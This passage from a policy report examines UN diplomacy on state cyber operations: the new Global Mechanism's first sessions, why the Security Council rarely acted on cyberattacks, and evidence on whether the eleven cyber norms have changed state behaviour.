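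interface considers the outcome a notable success for Western states, because much of the structure comes from the programme of action. Russia arguably did just as well. It kept the possibility of a treaty and the right to object to outside organisations, and it got a consensus rule that lets it block any decision it dislikes.

### How the Global Mechanism works

The forum's full name is long because diplomats more or less joined the titles of the two rival resolutions of 2018. Russia's title referred to "developments" in the field, and the American title to "advancing responsible State behaviour".

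All UN members belong to the Global Mechanism, which is a subsidiary body of the Assembly. It works in five-year cycles, with a plenary session in each of the first four years on threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity-building. In the fifth year, a review conference decides how the forum should work from then on, though not whether it should continue. The chair changes every two years.

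One thematic group deals with "specific challenges" in ICT security and the other with capacity-building. They share one week of meetings a year. Delegates can join online, which under UN practice makes the meetings informal, so the groups can send recommendations to the plenary but cannot adopt anything. The plenary makes all its decisions by consensus.

Companies, universities and campaign groups need accreditation to attend the plenary sessions and review conferences. As in the second OEWG, accredited organisations may submit papers and speak at a session set aside for them. The terms published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also let them speak after governments if there is time and the chair agrees. Their contributions must be technical and "apolitical".

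A single state can still block an application without giving a reason. The chair may spend up to three months trying to change that state's mind, but the applicant is excluded if the objection stands. Canada and Chile, with the support of 42 states, had proposed that objectors publish their reasons and that a majority vote settle the hardest cases. The final terms include neither proposal.

### The first sessions in 2026

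The Global Mechanism held its organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026 and elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that Russia disputed how López had been nominated, then argued that states must approve the leaders of the thematic groups by consensus. Iran, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba agreed. A larger coalition, including the EU states, Egypt, Nigeria and Japan, thought the chair could appoint them after consultation. The session ended without settling that question or the plenary agenda.

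López resolved both in time for the first substantive session, on 20–24 July. States adopted one agenda for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries by consensus, and López appointed people from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the groups. China complained that in almost thirty years of UN cyber talks nobody had made such appointments without consensus.

The exclusion of outside organisations caused more anger. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of the opening meeting, records the Dutch delegate saying that states had blocked 50 of 92 applicants. Russia alone had objected to 43. López had consulted all eight objecting governments, and none had changed its position. The EU complained that states had blocked even its own Institute for Security Studies.

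Russia replied that it was using a right everyone had agreed to, and that the organisations it rejected had made unfounded accusations about cyberattacks or spread propaganda. That standard could exclude almost any research group that publishes evidence about who carried out an attack. Russia also protested that others had blocked Russian organisations. According to the *EU Statement* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, Estonia objected to the security company Positive Technologies and publicly gave its reason, which was that the company was supporting Russian operations.

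The blocked organisations may still get into the thematic groups, which are scheduled to meet first on 7–11 December 2026. Canada, Portugal and Switzerland argue that states can object only to attendance at formal meetings. More than thirty organisations and experts took the same view in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). Iran maintains that the same terms apply to the thematic groups.

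Governments also disagreed in July about what the groups should discuss. Germany wanted the chair and the group leaders to propose a topic after consulting states, and mentioned ransomware and critical infrastructure. According to the United Nations transcript of the second meeting, China objected that choosing the topics with the most support would turn consensus into a kind of voting. China wanted states either to agree on topics or to be free to raise their own.

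Russia used the July session to press for legally binding agreements. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian information security association NAIIS, reports that Russia also proposed cyber exercises for developing countries under UN auspices.

### AI as a cyber threat

AI came up in these talks mainly as something that makes cyberattacks easier. Gafoor told the First Committee in October 2025 that the second OEWG had identified AI security as a threat for the first time, according to a United Nations transcript. During the negotiations, developing countries such as Indonesia and Mauritius had warned about the misuse of new technologies, and several delegations cited deepfakes and AI-written malware. The United States and Israel feared that too much attention to the risks would overshadow the benefits.

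States cut the earlier draft's text on AI and quantum computing to a short paragraph in the final report. The paragraph still mentions large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, notes that states also recognised a need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure. They adopted no norm specifically about AI.

A year later the warnings were more concrete. The EU told the July 2026 session that attackers were using new AI models to exploit previously unknown software flaws almost as soon as they discovered them. The Netherlands said language models made sophisticated operations easier, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were speeding up the trend. It added that defenders could use the same tools. Iran listed AI infrastructure among the targets of cyber and military attacks it blamed on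 the United States and Israel.

Not all delegations wanted the forum to take on AI more broadly. At the third meeting, New Zealand asked it to stick to what AI means for cybersecurity and leave wider governance to other UN processes, according to the UN transcript. López is well placed to keep the forum connected to that wider work because she also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026.

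### Did universal membership freeze the rules?

Opening the talks to everyone widened participation. The number of delegations speaking rose over the course of the second OEWG, according to interface, especially among African states in its last sessions. The change also shows in how small countries talk about the rules. Kiribati never had a seat in an expert group, but in July 2026 it called the framework a common foundation, "hard-won by consensus", and urged others to put it into practice before adding to it.

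Critics can point out that the eleven norms have not changed since 2015. Meyer (2026) argues in *Global Cyber Security*, a paper for the foundation ICT4Peace, that technology and great-power rivalry have moved faster than efforts to devise norms. The sixth GGE is also a rather awkward comparison for supporters of universal membership, because its 25 experts managed to mention the law of armed conflict in 2021, while both OEWGs left it out of their final reports.

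Opening the talks to all 193 UN members added many potential objectors and made agreement harder, but the consensus rule and the quarrel between the major powers probably did more to stop new prohibitions. Cuba, Iran, Belarus and Nicaragua, none of which sat in the sixth GGE, all called the application of humanitarian law contentious in 2025. But so did Russia and China, which had accepted the GGE's wording four years earlier and could have blocked consensus in a new expert group as well. The 2017 expert group had also failed over much the same legal questions, before the Assembly opened the talks.

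States made progress on practical cooperation. Between 2022 and 2024 they developed eight confidence-building measures, including the directory of contact points, and they now have a permanent forum for capacity-building. These add to what existed in 2015, but none of them forbids a cyber operation that states could lawfully carry out before.

Making the forum permanent could slow the harder negotiations further. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, from the EU-funded research project EU Cyber Direct, argues that the OEWG produced its texts because its mandate was about to expire. The Global Mechanism's nearest equivalent to that deadline is the review conference at the end of its first cycle, in 2030, but the annual meetings will continue even if the conference goes badly.

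## Why did the Security Council do so little about cyber operations?

While the General Assembly negotiated norms and then a permanent forum, the Security Council mostly only discussed cyber security, usually in meetings that could not make decisions. In November 2016 Spain and Senegal, then elected members, called the first meeting devoted to the subject, an Arria-formula meeting. Russia had taken the subject to the First Committee eighteen years earlier.

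Security Council Report lists 23 Council meetings on technology from that first one to the end of 2025. Fourteen were informal (thirteen Arria-formula meetings and one closed dialogue about drones). The list includes meetings on AI, peacekeeping equipment and hate speech on social media. Ten of the 23 meetings dealt mainly with cyber threats, and only three of those were formal.

| Date | Organisers | Subject | Format |
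|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Spain, Senegal | Cybersecurity and international peace | Arria-formula |
| May 2020 | Estonia, with four other states | Cyber stability and conflict prevention | Arria-formula |
| August 2020 | Indonesia, with three other states and the Red Cross | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Arria-formula |
| June 2021 | Estonia | Peace and security in cyberspace | Open debate |
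| December 2021 | Estonia, United Kingdom | Harm to civilians | Closed Arria-formula |
| May 2023 | Albania, United States | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Arria-formula |
| April 2024 | South Korea, Japan, United States | Changing cyber threats | Arria-formula |
| June 2024 | South Korea | Changing cyber threats | Open debate |
| November 2024 | United States | Ransomware attacks on hospitals | Formal briefing |
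| January 2025 | United States | Commercial spyware | Arria-formula |

Russia organised none of these meetings. The Council has no agenda item for ICTs and receives no regular report on them, so each meeting depends on a member choosing to arrange it. Estonia was the most interested in doing so. According to Security Council Report's *Cybersecurity*, a preview of the June 2021 debate, it had campaigned for its 2020–2021 seat partly on cybersecurity. It made that debate the main event of its month as Council president.

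The 2021 debate was the Council's first formal meeting on the subject. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that the difficulty of assigning blame for attacks could lead to "unintended armed responses and escalation", according to the United Nations' *‘Explosive’ Growth of Digital Technologies Creating New Potential for Conflict*. Most governments repeated what they had already agreed in the Assembly and spent much less time on what the Council itself might do.

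South Korea held the second open debate in June 2024, with almost seventy speakers. The head of the CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss organisation that helps victims of cyberattacks, said it had traced 3,225 attack campaigns since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. About 70 per cent of the attacks had affected organisations in countries outside the war, according to the United Nations' *Digital Breakthroughs Must Serve Betterment of People, Planet, Speakers Tell Security Council*. Neither debate led to a Council text on cybersecurity. The Council's only statement on technology, adopted in October 2024, concerns scientific developments in general.

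### Estonia's draft statement

After the 2021 debate, Estonia sought a presidential statement, drafting a text and consulting the other members one by one. The draft was mild. It apparently expressed concern about malicious uses of ICTs, called for cooperation and responsible behaviour, and recognised the Assembly's progress. It also noted that states' existing obligations under international law apply to their use of ICTs.

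Members generally supported these aims but disagreed over the language on international law. Some also worried that a Council text would pre-empt or interfere with the Assembly's talks. A presidential statement requires consensus, so Estonia dropped the draft.

The disagreement over international law came only three months after every UN member had accepted, in the first OEWG's report, that international law applies in cyberspace. Russia's speech in the debate, printed in full in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2021 from the President of the Security Council* (2021), helps explain the disagreement. Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, complained that Western states treated the law as applying "automatically", which in Russia's view would permit the use of force in cyberspace. He also accused them of presenting national opinions as a global consensus, and promised to oppose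 any attempt to revise the Assembly's agreements through the Council.

Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, had told the same meeting that the Charter applied "in its entirety". That would include Article 51, on self-defence, and disagreement over that article had helped prevent the fifth GGE from reaching consensus in 2017. A short sentence about international law could therefore reopen that dispute. The sentence might also matter more in a Council text than in an OEWG report, because the Council can impose sanctions and authorise force, and its members might later cite it when arguing for either.

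### Georgia, March 2020

In October 2019 a large cyberattack hit government institutions, courts, media outlets and private companies in Georgia. On 21 February 2020 Georgia described the attack in a letter to the Council's president. Georgia called on the international community to react appropriately but did not formally ask the Council to meet. Its diplomats then approached some Council members informally.

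These members apparently considered an open briefing. According to Security Council Report, the scale of the attack and wider reservations about a public meeting led them to discuss the attack under "any other business" instead, a standing item in the Council's closed consultations. A member can generally raise a subject under this item without everyone's agreement, and there is no public record.

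Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States raised the cyberattack on Georgia in the Security Council on 5 March 2020. Afterwards, they blamed Russian military intelligence in a joint statement to the press. Russia denied responsibility and said nobody had provided evidence. The Council took no formal action.

The three governments could have made the same accusation anywhere, although the setting probably gave it more weight. Georgia got some public support, but not an investigation or even a public discussion in which Russia would have had to answer the charge.

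### Lebanon, September 2024

On 17 and 18 September 2024, thousands of pagers and other communication devices exploded in Lebanon. The explosions killed civilians, injured many people and severely strained hospitals. Lebanon wrote to the Council on 19 September, accused Israel of a "large-scale cyberattack" and asked for an emergency meeting. Algeria, then an elected member, pushed for one. The Council met formally the next day, under its long-standing agenda item on the Middle East.

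Lebanon called the operation a "cyberattack", though the term only loosely fits an operation that killed people with explosions. Several members nevertheless addressed the cyber aspect and stressed that malicious uses of ICTs can cause direct physical harm.

Russia told the meeting that the world was "not powerless" against the misuse of ICTs, and pointed to the directory of contact points that the General Assembly's second OEWG had set up. It urged the parties, especially Lebanon, to use the directory, and asked any state that received a Lebanese request to examine it promptly. This let Russia discuss the incident in the Council while still treating the Assembly's work as the proper response.

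The directory was probably of little use in Lebanon's dispute with Israel, because Lebanon was already sure who was responsible and an Israeli official was unlikely to confirm it. Contacts in other countries might have helped more, for instance in finding out where the devices had come from.

The Council held a public meeting the day after Lebanon's letter, but discussed Georgia's case only in private, 13 days after Georgia's letter. In Lebanon's case, people had died, the government had asked for a meeting, and the Council already had an agenda item that covered the region. None of this was true of Georgia's case in 2020. All three factors would have made a meeting more likely after almost any kind of attack, cyber or not.

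### Letters without requests

Many governments write to the UN about cyberattacks without pursuing the matter further. In September 2022 Albania told the Council that it had broken off diplomatic relations with Iran over a "heavy cyberattack" on its government systems, which Iran denied carrying out. Iran has sent several letters about attacks on its nuclear sites and its steel and petrochemical industries, which it blames on Israel, with American support. Moldova wrote in September 2025 to accuse Russia of cyberattacks and disinformation around its parliamentary elections. Russia has complained to the Secretary-General of more than 12 million cyberattacks on its election commission's website, and mainly blames the United States.

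Security Council Report finds that few such letters invoke Article 39, which covers threats to the peace. In the cases it describes, several governments complained of violated sovereignty or threats to national security, but none called the incident a "use of force" or an "armed attack". States have also rarely asked the Council to meet about a particular cyberattack, so Lebanon's request was unusual.

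Albania is the most striking case because it held an elected seat on the Council at the time. Eight months after Albania's letter, Albania and the United States organised an Arria-formula meeting, but the meeting covered attacks on critical infrastructure in general.

A state that alleges an armed attack will face questions about whether it plans to respond with force. It may also have to show how it knows who was responsible, which could expose its intelligence sources. If it expects the Council to do nothing, it has little reason to take these risks. The Council has therefore been inactive partly because states have asked little of it, and its inactivity may in turn discourage them from asking for more.

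### The case for leaving cyber to the Assembly

Opponents of a larger Council role have different aims. Egypt's main concern is who makes the rules. It said in the 2024 debate that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body" on matters that need inclusive and transparent talks. Egypt had no seat on the Council that year, so it could not have voted on any rules the Council made.

Brazil agreed that the Assembly was the right forum. It pointed out that the Council had already failed twice in 2024 to adopt a resolution on weapons in outer space. Both times, delegations had objected to bringing the Council a complex subject that the full membership could handle better. At the Arria-formula meeting in May 2023, Brazil had also warned that another forum for cyber talks would use up scarce diplomatic resources and make consensus harder. This is a practical worry for small missions,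 where one diplomat may cover several subjects. Even so, Brazil accepted that the Council might have to respond to a specific cyber incident with tangible effects on peace and security.

China objected on grounds of expertise when the Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in November 2024. It called the subject "highly specialized and technical" and said it preferred more specialised platforms. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, does have a technical side, but its effect on a hospital is not hard for a diplomat to understand.

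China has not always opposed Council discussions. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, reports that at the Arria-formula meeting of April 2024, China welcomed an active role for the Council, while Russia said it did not see what the Council could add. China had also organised an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies in May 2021.

Russia has made the broadest case against Council involvement, and it uses all of these arguments:

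- Inclusiveness: moving the subject to the Council shuts out every state without a seat there.
- Expertise: cyber security has its own peculiarities and belongs in specialised forums.
- Duplication: spreading it across several UN bodies "could nullify all the results achieved over decades" in the Assembly.
- Attribution: the source of an attack is extremely hard to identify, so Council debates may become "another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations".

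Russia adds that states have not even agreed which malicious uses of ICTs could directly threaten international peace. It also accuses Western governments of blaming cyberattacks on "inconvenient countries" without complete proof. Russia has an interest in this argument because it is one of the countries that Western governments accuse most often. But the standard of proof it asks for would also protect a government that was wrongly blamed.

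### The case for a Council role

South Korea answered these objections in June 2024 with a fairly modest plan. Its foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, told members that the Council "must not bury its head in the sand" and proposed three steps. The Council would ask for a regular report on how cyber threats affect peace and security. It would then consider cyber questions in its existing work on subjects such as sanctions, terrorism and the spread of weapons. Finally, it would meet to discuss malicious cyber activities and use its existing tools to hold those responsible to account.

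North Korea was Cho's main example. A UN panel of experts monitoring the sanctions on the country had investigated about sixty suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023. According to Cho, the panel had reported that cyber theft and similar activities paid for 40 per cent of North Korea's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. If so, hackers were helping North Korea defeat sanctions that the Council itself had imposed, which made the hacking the Council's concern.

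Germany went further on disputes, suggesting that the Council could put international cyber conflicts on its agenda, investigate them or help the parties settle them peacefully. The Council's power under Article 34 to investigate disputes easily covers an argument between two governments over who attacked a power station. Australia has pointed out that the Council could also refer a cyber dispute to the International Court of Justice.

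Austria thought the question was simpler than other states made it. Its delegate said that cyber activities take place "in the real world" and need no separate set of rules, according to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9662nd meeting* (2024). The Council deals with how states behave, and that includes cyberattacks by states. The United Kingdom had made a similar point in 2021, when it said that the Council should respond to cyber threats as it would to conventional ones.

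Supporters can answer the concern about duplication by pointing to other subjects that the two bodies share. The Stimson Center's *Addressing International Cyber Peace and Security* (2024) notes that the Council has also taken up small arms and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, both of which belong to the First Committee's field.

The two sides were closer than their speeches suggested. South Korea, speaking for the European Union and 63 states, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, said that the Council's role must reinforce and complement the Assembly's work. Switzerland wanted the Council to follow cyber threats regularly but said that it was not for the Council to develop rules of behaviour. Mozambique wanted the Council to help set norms, and Germany spoke of its potential for "norm-building", but few other supporters of a Council role asked for this, so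 Egypt was mostly objecting to something its opponents had not proposed. The harder disagreement was over whether the Council should examine particular attacks, and on that question Brazil was closer to Germany than to Russia.

### Which explanation fits the record?

Lack of legal power explains very little of the Council's inaction. The Council has wide latitude in deciding what threatens the peace, and Article 41 lets it order states to cut off communications, which arguably include the internet. It is unclear whether the Council may authorise a cyber operation under Article 42, which mentions only "air, sea, or land forces", but nobody has proposed anything nearly that drastic.

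The Council judges threats to international peace case by case, so it can act without a general agreement on when a cyberattack is such a threat. Russia is right that states have not reached one. The Council also does not have to decide whether a cyberattack counts as an "armed attack" under Article 51, because something much less serious can threaten the peace.

The Council has legislated on computer networks when the suspects were terrorists. Resolution 2341 of 2017 called on states to protect critical infrastructure from terrorist attacks and named cybersecurity as part of that effort, and it remains the only Council resolution to use the word. Other counter-terrorism resolutions deal with online recruitment, fundraising and digital evidence. The Council evidently did not find the subject too technical, and its fifteen members were willing to instruct other states. They could agree because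 no member was defending the terrorists, whereas the suspects in a state cyberattack may include a Council member or one of its allies.

This makes the veto a much better explanation, although it has mostly had its effect without being cast. Estonia's draft never came to a vote, and any of the fifteen members could have blocked it. In the Georgian case, the three governments that blamed Russia knew it could veto any enforcement measure. They might have tried a resolution on the peaceful settlement of disputes instead, since a party to the dispute must abstain when the Council votes on one. But they would first have had to establish that Russia was a party, which Russia would surely have denied.

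Russia used its veto in March 2024 to end the work of the panel on North Korea, a few days before the Council's April meeting on cyber threats. At that meeting, it argued that the sanctions had pushed North Korea into illicit ways of earning money and needed a serious re-evaluation. The veto removed one of the few UN bodies that had investigated who was behind particular cyberattacks, which is hard to reconcile with Russia's complaint that such accusations lack proof.

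A permanent member can run cyber operations and still support a Council role. The United Kingdom said in the 2021 debate that it was developing such operations and would use them to defend itself. Iran accuses the United States of helping Israel carry out cyber operations against Iranian nuclear facilities. Both the United Kingdom and the United States still support more Council work on cyber threats. They can do so at little risk because, as permanent members, they can veto any resolution against them.

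The veto also explains the Council's inaction better in some cases than in others. Albania blamed Iran, which has no veto, for a cyberattack and still did not press the Council to act. Russia might have vetoed a resolution to protect Iran, but it could not have vetoed a meeting.

The difficulty of attributing cyberattacks explains some of the Council's caution, but less than Russia suggests. The Council regularly discusses attacks that the accused government denies. In August 2021 members raised a drone attack on the oil tanker *Mercer Street* under "any other business", although Iran denied responsibility. In September 2025 Poland got an emergency meeting two days after it wrote to the Council about Russian drones in its airspace, an accusation Russia called baseless. Drones do leave wreckage that other governments can inspect, while the evidence for a cyberattack often consists of computer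 records and secret intelligence. This is a good reason to be careful about naming a culprit, but a weaker reason not to meet. It could even be an argument for an investigation under Article 34.

Distrust of lawmaking by the fifteen-member Security Council is genuine and extends well beyond the governments that Western states accuse of cyberattacks. This helps explain why the Council has produced no cyber norms of its own. The Council's inaction on individual attacks must have other causes, because even Brazil, one of the clearest critics of Council rule-making, accepted that the Council might have to respond to them.

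The First Committee's head start made all these objections easier to sustain. By the time the Council held its first formal debate on the subject in 2021, the Assembly had been working on it for 23 years. A member that disliked a Council text could say that it was protecting the Assembly's work, which was easier to defend than self-interest. The Council could still take on a larger role, but it would have to show what it can add, and on cyber its supporters have mostly offered reports and meetings.

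The veto and the victims' reluctance to ask for help best explain why the Council did so little about particular attacks. Distrust of the Council as a lawmaker and the Assembly's earlier start on the issue better explain why the Council wrote no rules.

### A choice or a default?

In 1998, Russia chose the First Committee as the place to make rules on cyber operations. It wanted general principles and eventually a treaty, and the United States could have vetoed any Council resolution on the subject. Other governments have confirmed that choice many times since. Most governments that want the Council to do more about cyber threats still want the Assembly to write the norms.

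The First Committee became the venue for dealing with particular attacks more by default than by choice. Its expert groups and working groups had no mandate to investigate who attacked Georgia or Albania, and they worked by consensus, so the accused state could have blocked any finding against it. The Security Council can investigate, but its members have never agreed to do so for a cyberattack. A victim can therefore only use the contact directory, write to the UN, and act alone or with its allies. Albania, for example, broke off relations with Iran before the Council had discussed the attack.

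## Have the cyber norms changed what states do?

There is good evidence that states endorse the eleven cyber norms, some evidence that they are preparing to apply them, and very little that they hold back from attacks because of them. A government can endorse the norms without preparing to apply them, or set up the right offices and pass the right laws while its hackers carry on as before. The Security Council has never ruled on whether a state broke the norms, and the General Assembly's groups had no mandate to do so. Any effect therefore depends on what governments do on their own.

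### Endorsement

Almost every government accepts the norms, at least formally. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, found no state on record as explicitly opposing them. It is part of a volume edited by Dominioni and Persi Paoli that drew on 3,210 statements states delivered in the second OEWG, so an outright opponent had many chances to speak.

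Cuba and Iran, however, question the norms' legitimacy because a small group wrote them in 2015, although the Assembly then endorsed that group's report without a vote. Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua doubt that voluntary norms can keep the peace. Russia has also argued that keeping the norms voluntary benefits only the states with the most advanced capabilities. That is a reasonable criticism of voluntary rules, but it is odd for Russia to make it, since Russia is one of those states.

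### The contact directory

The clearest sign of practical preparation is the directory of contact points. When it opened on 9 May 2024, 92 states had nominated a contact, according to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026). Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) puts the number at 116 in February 2025, and Security Council Report puts it at 121, or 63 per cent of UN members, in January 2026. Growth has slowed, from 24 more states in the first nine months to five in the next eleven.

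In June 2024 the UN's disarmament office tested the directory by emailing all the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. Diplomats call this a "ping test". Dominioni does not report how many replied. In March 2025 the UN ran its first simulation exercise for the contacts, but by the end of the OEWG states had still not agreed on a standard form for their messages.

States deliberately kept the directory limited. Proposals to add real-time information sharing and a way to settle disputes raised concerns, and some governments objected to using the directory to pass political judgement on another state's conduct. A government that receives a question through the directory does not have to give a useful answer.

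At the Global Mechanism's July 2026 session, Argentina said that the directory's success would depend not only on ping tests but also on whether states trusted it enough to use it when needed. Vanuatu said that its officials must also run a 24-hour network under the cybercrime convention, links between emergency response teams, and regional arrangements, and that the same few people often do all of this, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia also wants a better directory, NAIIS reports.

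James Lewis, who wrote the RUSI commentary on UN norms, doubts that confidence-building measures do much for peace, because most of the countries exchanging information were never likely to attack one another. Regional arrangements may be more useful. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, published by interface, notes that these arrangements often include neighbours with strained relations as well as like-minded partners.

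### Surveys and legal positions

UNIDIR hosts a voluntary National Survey in which governments list what they have done in line with the 2015 experts' recommendations and identify obstacles or gaps in their capacity. It has four parts, on international law, norms, confidence-building measures and capacity-building. Governments choose whether to publish their answers.

This design helps a government find out what it lacks and ask for assistance. South Korea and Ghana said the survey had helped them make domestic policy. The design is much less suited to measuring compliance, because the governments that have done the most have the most reason to publish, and a list of measures taken is unlikely to include a secret operation abroad.

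Russia and Iran opposed tools for implementing the existing norms. Kastelic notes that Russia nonetheless gave the OEWG a review of how its own legislation complied with the norms. A country's laws can match the norms while other governments accuse its intelligence services of attacking power grids.

The second OEWG also did not finish a checklist of practical steps for each norm. The Stimson Center has long favoured such tools because they make it easier to hold states to their commitments, but Lewis says this one sets a very low standard, with steps such as acknowledging receipt of a message. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has developed its own checklist, so governments in that region do not have to wait for the UN.

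More states are explaining how they think international law applies to their cyber operations. By 2025 more than 35 had published a position, and the African Union had published one for its region, according to the Stimson Center. The states that published their own make up roughly a fifth of the UN's membership.

These papers matter for the norms because the sixth norm, on critical infrastructure, covers only activity that breaks a state's legal obligations. A government that has never said what it thinks the law prohibits can more easily claim after an attack that it was lawful. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a collection of short expert assessments, treats the work that led to these papers as the second OEWG's main legacy on international law, although much of that work took place outside the formal talks.

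### Attacks since 2015

On 23 December 2015, the day the Assembly asked all states to be guided by the new norms, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. US prosecutors later charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the attack. The norms were too new to have prevented it, but governments have blamed other states for many serious cyber operations since.

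| Operation | Who blamed whom | Did the accusers cite the norms? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | The UK, the US and others blamed Russia's military in February 2018 | The White House did not; the EU cited the 2015 report in April 2018 but did not name Russia | US sanctions in 2018; EU sanctions and US criminal charges in 2020 |
| Viasat, February 2022 | The EU, the UK, the US and others blamed Russia in May 2022 | The EU did | Condemnation, on top of wider sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine |
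| Albanian government systems, July 2022 | Albania and the US blamed Iran in September 2022 | The US did | Albania broke off relations; the US imposed sanctions; a second attack followed |
| French organisations, from 2021 | France blamed the GRU in April 2025 | France did | Public condemnation |
| Czech foreign ministry, from 2022 | Czechia blamed China in May 2025 | Czechia did | Czechia summoned the Chinese ambassador |

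NotPetya looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. It spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including the shipping group Maersk. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Much of the damage outside Ukraine may have been accidental, which could have given Russia a defence under the sixth norm if it had admitted responsibility, but Russia denied the attack.

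About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a network belonging to Viasat, an American satellite company. Ukraine's armed forces also used the network. The attack also cut remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany. The EU called it contrary to the expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set for responsible behaviour. A military communications link can be a lawful target in war, but the invasion was illegal, and the effects on civilians reached well beyond Ukraine.

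The attack on **Albania** is the clearest breach of the three, if Iran was responsible. The two countries were at peace, and the attack disrupted online public services. The White House accused Iran of disregarding the norm against damaging critical infrastructure and noted that Albania regarded the affected networks as critical. That helped because states have no agreed definition of critical infrastructure. But within days of the accusation, attackers hit Albania's border control system, and Albania blamed Iran again. Iran has denied involvement.

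The French and Czech cases mainly concern spying, which the norms do not mention. RUSI reports that both governments still referred to the norms in their accusations. France told Russia that its actions were contrary to norms Russia had accepted.

The US accusation of February 2025 also fits the norms awkwardly. At the OEWG, the United States condemned China for "pre-positioning" on the networks of critical infrastructure in America and elsewhere, which means gaining access that could be used to cause damage later. China replied by asking the United States to assure the world that it had never done the same. Pre-positioning by either country would not clearly breach the sixth norm.

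Some recent operations did more than gain access. In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at about thirty Polish wind and solar farms, and tried to destroy data at a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. The power stayed on. The Polish government blamed groups linked to Russian intelligence.

On 3 January 2026, much of Caracas lost power as US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said American expertise had turned off the lights. If US forces used a cyber operation, whether it broke the sixth norm would depend partly on whether the raid was lawful. Many governments said it was not. The case is awkward for the United States, which had invoked the same norm on Albania's behalf.

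### What incident counts can tell us

Several projects list cyber operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' Cyber Operations Tracker, for example, covers publicly known operations by states since 2005. Such lists are useful for finding cases, but they cannot easily show whether states have become more restrained.

An operation reaches a public list only if it is detected, disclosed and linked to a state, and some cases are lost at each step. Attackers can leave false clues, and even if investigators trace an attack to a particular device, they may not learn who ordered it. Security Council Report notes that many governments also want strong evidence before they publicly accuse another state, because a mistake could have serious diplomatic consequences.

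The share of operations that becomes public also changes over time. Suppose the public learned about 20 of the 100 damaging operations that states carried out in one year, and about 30 of the 60 they carried out ten years later. A database of publicly known operations would show a rise from 20 to 30, although the real number had fallen by 40 per cent.

The norms may contribute to this problem. They give governments a reason to publish accusations, so they could increase recorded breaches even if they reduced actual ones. France, for instance, did not publicly attribute cyber operations to another state until 2025, and some of those operations were years old. The lists also tend to over-represent countries with large security companies and an open press, where researchers are more likely to find and report an attack.

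A narrower, more informative comparison would track one kind of activity by one country's hackers before and after a specific promise. The best-known example is an agreement made outside the UN.

### The US–China understanding of 2015

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by cyber means to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise left both governments free to spy for national security. Like the eleven norms, it was a political commitment, but it was much more specific than most of them. G20 leaders endorsed similar language soon afterwards.

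In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye examined 262 intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The number of intrusions fell by about 90 per cent in the last two years of that period.

The agreement probably does not explain the whole decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Security companies were also exposing Chinese operations in detail, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and tightening control over them. After newspapers reported in August 2015 that Washington was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, China sent a senior security official to negotiate before Xi's visit. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so its count would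 also have fallen if some groups had become better at hiding.

Accounts differ on how long the effect lasted. Lewis writes that the agreement collapsed after a few months, when Chinese hackers resumed commercial spying without objection from the United States. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts against American firms within weeks of the announcement, but FireEye's numbers were still low nine months later. The United States did eventually object. In November 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said publicly that China was violating the agreement, and the next month prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The effect probably lasted longer than a few months, but it had clearly worn off by 2018.

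The two governments also understood their promise differently. Both accepted that a state could spy on a company for national security. According to Lewis, China argued that this included stealing purely commercial technology to build up its technological base. Under that interpretation, the promise prohibited very little. He adds that China's government was either unable or unwilling to control theft by private hackers.

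The episode suggests that a state can reduce a particular kind of hacking when it faces a real penalty. The written promise probably helped, because it specified what China had to stop doing to avoid sanctions. But China stopped keeping the promise as the pressure faded and relations got worse. States rarely face this kind of pressure to follow the UN norms.

### The case that the norms matter

Supporters of the norms do not expect them to stop attacks immediately. Louise Marie Hurel, writing in the RUSI collection, argues that UN diplomacy works by creating reference points that governments can use later. When France accused Russia in 2025, it could use a standard that Russia had already accepted. The same standard lets countries outside Western alliances support a victim without simply siding with the United States.

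The wider system can also help small countries. After a cyberattack on its health system in 2025, Tonga got rapid help from its partners and later joined Australia and New Zealand in a public attribution. Tonga described this at the UN as confidence-building in practice, without saying who was responsible. Its established relationships in the region probably helped more than the UN directory, which Tonga was still working to use fully.

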